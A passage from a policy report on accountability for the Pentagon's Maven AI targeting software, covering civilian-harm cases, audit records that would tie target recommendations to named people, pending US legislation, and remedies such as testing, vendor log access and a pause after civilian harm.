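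Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm, and that finding holds despite these objections because the burden of proof is on those who say it did. The figures do not show that Maven increased the harm either. Shabibi writes that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases, since the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used it. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", a statement of aims that includes no evidence from Somalia.

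The military's figures are also a poor guide. In 2019 US Africa Command, which runs the campaign, said that none of its 110 strikes since June 2017 had harmed a civilian. By February 2020 it accepted two deaths, a woman and a child near the town of El Buur in April 2018, while Airwars put the toll at between 71 and 139, according to The Intercept (2020). The Pentagon's investigation of the El Buur strike, which The Intercept (2023) later published, found that the staff had followed standard procedures. Such a finding leaves nobody to answer for the deaths unless investigators also ask who wrote the procedures. Nothing published connects the strike to Maven. Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. It had announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the start of December, according to DeCamp (2026).

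A few strikes elsewhere can be tied to the software. In October 2019, during the raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to the survivor, Barakat, the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. The attack killed his two friends and blew off his right arm. If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle but the military was mistaken about who was inside. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

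In February 2024 Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven's computer vision had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, this was the first time the US military had said so publicly about particular strikes. The Pentagon later accepted that those strikes had caused one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. But in March 2026 a US spokesperson said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in a specific strike.

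## Records and rules that would tie a recommendation to a person

If the US military cannot tell whether it used AI in a particular strike, an investigator who suspects a software error cannot find out which setting caused it, let alone who chose that setting. Interviews are a poor substitute for records, since few people will remember one target among several hundred. The software would have to log the settings and who chose them automatically while the targeting cell is working.

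### What an investigator would need

Suppose an American strike destroyed the imaginary clinic at 9:20 a.m., about seven hours after an engineer loosened the detector. The investigator would work backwards from the approval through entries like these.

| Entry | What it shows in the clinic case | Who has to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The commander approved the strike at 8:50 after reading a one-page brief | The commander, and whoever wrote the brief |
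| Warnings | An alert about old data appeared at 8:41, and the analyst closed it after four seconds | The analyst, and whoever set the pace of work |
| Screen | The map had no blue outline around the building and no date beside its label | Whoever designed that view |
| Data sources | The satellite image was three weeks old, and the building's label was six years old | The agency that maintains the label |
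| Threshold | An engineer lowered it from 0.80 to 0.75 at 2:10 | The engineer, the major who asked, and anyone who accepted the change |
| Model version | An eleven-day-old version of the detector gave the building a score of 0.76 | Whoever tested and released that version |

The score and the threshold show whether the engineer's change put the clinic on the list. With a score of 0.76, the clinic would have stayed off under the old threshold, so the change put it there. If it had scored 0.93, it would have been listed either way, and the investigator could stop asking the engineer about it.

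The system has to save what each person saw at the time. If an investigator opens the same page a week later, the no-strike list may have reloaded, and a clinic may have a blue outline that it lacked on the morning in question. Each source also needs two dates, one for when somebody observed the building and one for when the data reached Maven. A newly arrived label can describe a building as it stood years ago, as the label on the Minab school did.

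The record should include each warning an analyst dismisses. An administrator may be able to switch off a type of alert for a whole command, so the record should include that choice and the name of the person who made it. It should also show how many targets the analyst handled that hour. Otherwise, a four-second decision will look careless even if the workload allowed no more time. If a language model wrote a summary, the system has to keep the question, the documents the model searched and the exact answer, because the same question may produce a different answer the next day.

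Storage is not a serious obstacle. At the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, a headquarters would make 24,000 a day. If each record took up 10 megabytes, a day's records would take up 240 gigabytes, and one 20-terabyte drive would last almost twelve weeks.

The government needs its own copy of the record, because a supplier that faces a lawsuit should not hold the only copy of the evidence. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, cites a September 2025 Army memo about a battlefield communications system from Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and other contractors. The memo found "critical deficiencies" because the Army could not control what users did or saw on the system. The Army said it dealt with the problems immediately. Engineers can also add to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. Anyone who altered an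 old entry would then have to recalculate every later code, and the altered record would still not match the government's copy.

### What the rules now require

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Senior officials must review autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with some exceptions. Maven proposes targets and leaves the attack to aircraft and missiles, so it largely falls outside these rules. Toh and Ayoub point out that, even for the weapons it covers, the directive does not settle who answers if one harms civilians unlawfully.

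The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles apply more widely. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) quotes one of them, that the department's personnel remain "responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI capabilities". Another, "traceable", calls for auditable methods, data sources and documentation. Both are sound, but neither requires a headquarters to record who changed a threshold on a particular night.

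A national security memorandum from the Biden administration appeared to cover software that identifies targets. Agencies had to list their high-impact uses of AI but did not have to show Congress the list. In March 2026 Toh and Ayoub urged the White House to strengthen these rules by requiring evidence in every impact assessment, limiting waivers to a year and publishing unclassified summaries. President Trump instead replaced the memorandum on 5 June. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from governance first to speed first. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the new memorandum tells agencies to keep the AI systems they use controllable and to preserve clear lines of accountability. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new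 memorandum supports legal rights only in words.

Trump also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by early September. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully lies with "the human operator and the chain of command" and not with the software. A company engineer is usually neither the operator nor in the chain of command, so on this account the engineer has no responsibility for lawful use.

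Other rules deal with software and models in general. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold report that the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. Such rules can improve the product that reaches a headquarters, but an investigator also needs to know what people there did to it afterwards.

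### Bills in Congress

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that is intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, that includes developing targets and matching weapons to them, which describes Maven. The Senate committee's version would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military plans attacks with AI, but NOTUS reports that it does not define that phrase. The committee also adopted an amendment from Senator Mark Kelly to keep people involved in the kill chain.

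*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that by mid-October the full House had passed its defense authorization bill, while the Senate text was still the committee's version. A week later, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards.

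The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026) is the bill that comes closest to requiring the record described above. It has a section on "accountable individuals" for each system it covers. MeriTalk reports that it would require the Pentagon to keep records of decisions and target selection for later review, and to review a system again after significant changes to its AI. According to The Debrief's *We Must Act Now*, the bill would also protect whistleblowers who work on military AI. That protection could help an engineer who knows about a bad setting.

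The HALO Act covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems whose AI can "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets". Maven recommends targets, but a Pentagon lawyer could argue that it is not a weapon system. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap. A bill on Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's website (U.S. Senate, 2026) avoids this difficulty by listing "intelligence support to lethal targeting" among high-consequence uses of AI.

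### Four remedies

| Remedy | Who would have to answer | Cost in speed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer approves every change to a live system | The officer, to the chain of command | Minutes for each change, or hours a day in a busy headquarters | Faults the officer cannot recognise |
| Independent testers check each update | The testers, and anyone who releases an update that failed | An hour or so for a short test, months for a full one | Old or wrong data about a building |
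| Contracts give investigators the company's logs and staff | The company, with its engineers as witnesses | Almost none during operations | Any penalty the contract does not provide |
| Engineers join the forces or the civil service | The engineer, to a commander or agency | Years to recruit and train, but little afterwards | Software that the company still controls |

#### An officer's approval

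If an officer approved an engineer's change to the system, the change would become an official decision, and the military could question or discipline the officer for it. But an officer who needs 15 minutes to understand each change would spend five hours reviewing a day's work if the headquarters makes 20 changes a day, and 75 hours if AI agents write 300. A command would probably have to require approval only for changes that could add, remove or reorder targets, or hide a warning.

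Gillibrand's bill applies a similar idea at a higher level. It would require senior Pentagon leaders to approve high-consequence uses of AI and Congress to be notified, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. The leaders' approval would cover the use of AI for targeting, but not each later adjustment.

Retired Air Force Lieutenant General Bill Bender told Air & Space Forces Magazine that targeting AI needs legislative oversight, but worried that officials would be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improved. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, objected that it is almost impossible to understand how such software reaches a decision. An officer can still approve a new threshold by comparing the lists that the old and new settings produce. This works less well for a new language model, because its effects are much harder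 to list.

#### Testing after each update

Testing every update would have caught some known problems, provided the tests matched the conditions of use. Maven's success rate for tanks was about 60% in near-perfect conditions but 30% in falling snow, according to the Bloomberg figures that Toh and Ayoub cite. In a 2021 test, an Air Force system detected only 25% of missile threats because the footage came from a different angle than its training images. In a Navy exercise, drone boats from one company had trouble running another company's software, a fault that separate tests of each product could easily miss.

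Finding rare errors takes large tests. If an update makes a detector mistake one clinic in 100 for a military site, a test with 100 pictures of clinics would miss the fault about 37% of the time, because the chance of getting all 100 right is 0.99^100. Testers would need about 300 pictures to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake.

A command could test each update on a fixed set of pictures in about an hour and do the full evaluation later, since that takes 90 days under NGA's accreditation process. The short test would have suited the overnight retraining for Ukraine, which could not wait three months.

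Toh and Ayoub want the Pentagon's weapons-testing office to examine more AI programmes and keep publishing its results, but Hegseth has cut its staff to 45 and ended its contractor support. The office oversees 268 weapons systems, or about six for each remaining employee. Some industry leaders want "more mature vendors" to certify their own software. Toh and Ayoub compare this to American regulators letting Boeing check its own aircraft before two fatal crashes. In 2025 the Stimson Center's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* warned that the defence bill then before Congress would weaken testing requirements, a change with broad support from the defence industry.

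#### Access to the company's logs and staff

A contract could require the supplier to keep its change logs for several years, give them to investigators and make its engineers available for interview. This would barely slow a targeting cell, because the work comes after the strike. The terms would make the contract harder to negotiate and probably more expensive.

Toh and Ayoub recommend that the Pentagon use its existing powers to negotiate rights to the data it needs to audit commercial systems. They call proprietary military AI a "triple black box" because trade secrets add to national security secrecy and the difficulty of explaining AI. Suppliers have reason to resist. Companies that sell to police and intelligence agencies have invoked intellectual property law and confidentiality agreements to make agencies withhold information. An early decision in the F-35 fighter programme gave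 Lockheed Martin control of maintenance, which has made it difficult for the Pentagon to oversee repairs and control costs.

The Pentagon has the power to require logs from its suppliers. It already requires them to accept "any lawful use" of their models, under a policy adopted in January 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In a client note, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the accountability part of Trump's memorandum to become contract requirements. The firm also says the memorandum tells agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the administration's policy. Officials could use this to end agreements with a supplier that hides its errors, or with one that raises objections, as Anthropic did.

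#### Engineers inside the government

If the engineer were a soldier or a civil servant, a commander or agency could demand an explanation directly, as Ukraine's defence ministry can with Delta's developers. A uniformed engineer could also act on an officer's order without consulting a contract. But the Pentagon would have to recruit people whom technology companies pay far more, and a sergeant who can adjust Maven may still need Palantir to explain the underlying software. Bereaved families would also lose the chance to sue the engineer.

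Congress has considered reserving a function of the planned Golden Dome missile shield for the government. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes a clause in an annual defence bill that treats the function as inherently governmental. The clause appeared to be a response to companies that wanted to own the system and sell access by subscription. The article criticises the bill for leaving the same subscription model untouched in surveillance and targeting, including Maven. Companies that depend on subscriptions would probably oppose extending the clause to those areas. The Army has commissioned technology executives part-time, which brings in some of their knowledge but leaves the daily engineering with suppliers.

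### A pause after grave civilian harm

American forces kept using Maven after the Minab strike, while investigators were still working out what had happened. In his July 2026 article, Hudson called for a "civilian stop rule". Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the relevant system in comparable missions and start an independent review of the data and approvals. The government would also have to explain the system's role publicly. Hudson compares the rule with the "error budget" some software teams use, under which they stop releasing new versions once a service has failed more than an agreed amount. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended that armed forces re-test or suspend AI systems when doubts arise about their safety, reliability or legality. Hudson notes that the House bill contains no automatic pause.

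The military would object that an enemy does not stop fighting during a review. Switching off Maven everywhere could also cause errors, since staff would have to copy coordinates by hand again. Hudson's limit to comparable missions partly answers this objection. After Minab, commanders could have stopped using old records to attack fixed sites until analysts had checked the records against recent images, while still using Maven to follow mobile launchers.

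The trigger for a pause is harder to design, because if the Pentagon decides which reports are credible, a commander who doubts a report also avoids a pause. The Pentagon's *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (2026), a memo of 9 June, forbids staff to cite as authoritative any figures from designated terrorist organisations or the government bodies they control. Staff who lack credible figures must say that they cannot give an assessment, and may not estimate. A stop rule that waited for the Pentagon to announce a death toll might therefore never take effect, although the concern about inflated numbers is reasonable and the memo covers public statements, not internal inquiries. An inspector general could start the pause instead, on evidence such as a list of named victims.

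The review would also need staff. Hegseth's cuts reportedly left fewer than 20 civilian-harm specialists across the Pentagon, and one at Central Command. If 20 people shared the 13,000 strikes of the Iran war, each would have 650. Reviewing only one strike in 50 would still leave each person with 13 cases, and a single case like Minab can occupy investigators for weeks. The June memo still cites the Pentagon's 2023 instruction on civilian harm, though most of the staff are gone. Commanders and their lawyers had a legal duty to protect civilians at Minab, as supporters of the cuts could point out, but they had less help in carrying it out.

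Toh and Ayoub found that the Pentagon's framework for investigating civilian harm does not address the role of AI, so the rehired specialists would also need instructions to ask for the software version, the settings and the names of the people responsible for them. Toh and Ayoub also propose building on Senator Peter Welch's AWARE Act, which would require annual risk assessments of AI weapons. These assessments could show Congress that a type of system fails too often, but they would come too late to stop a strike planned for the next day.

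### Palantir's new pitch

In November 2026 Palantir was emphasising civilian protection, which TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) linked to the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. *Palantir Hires Former Democratic Senator and Braces for Political Backlash* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the company has hired Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator, for a role he described as "advisory in nature" and "not lobbying". Palantir earned nearly $2 billion from the US government in 2025, much of it from the Pentagon.

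Palantir's pitch could be true even though the company has a commercial motive. The check for outdated intelligence that it added to Maven after Minab could save lives. The company could support its case by asking the Pentagon to publish how many targets the check has stopped, and by letting independent testers plant known errors to see how many the check finds.

A committee in the new Congress could also subpoena a company's change logs and call its engineers to testify, even if the Pentagon's contract gives investigators no such access. Much of the evidence would be classified, so the committee might have to hear it in private.
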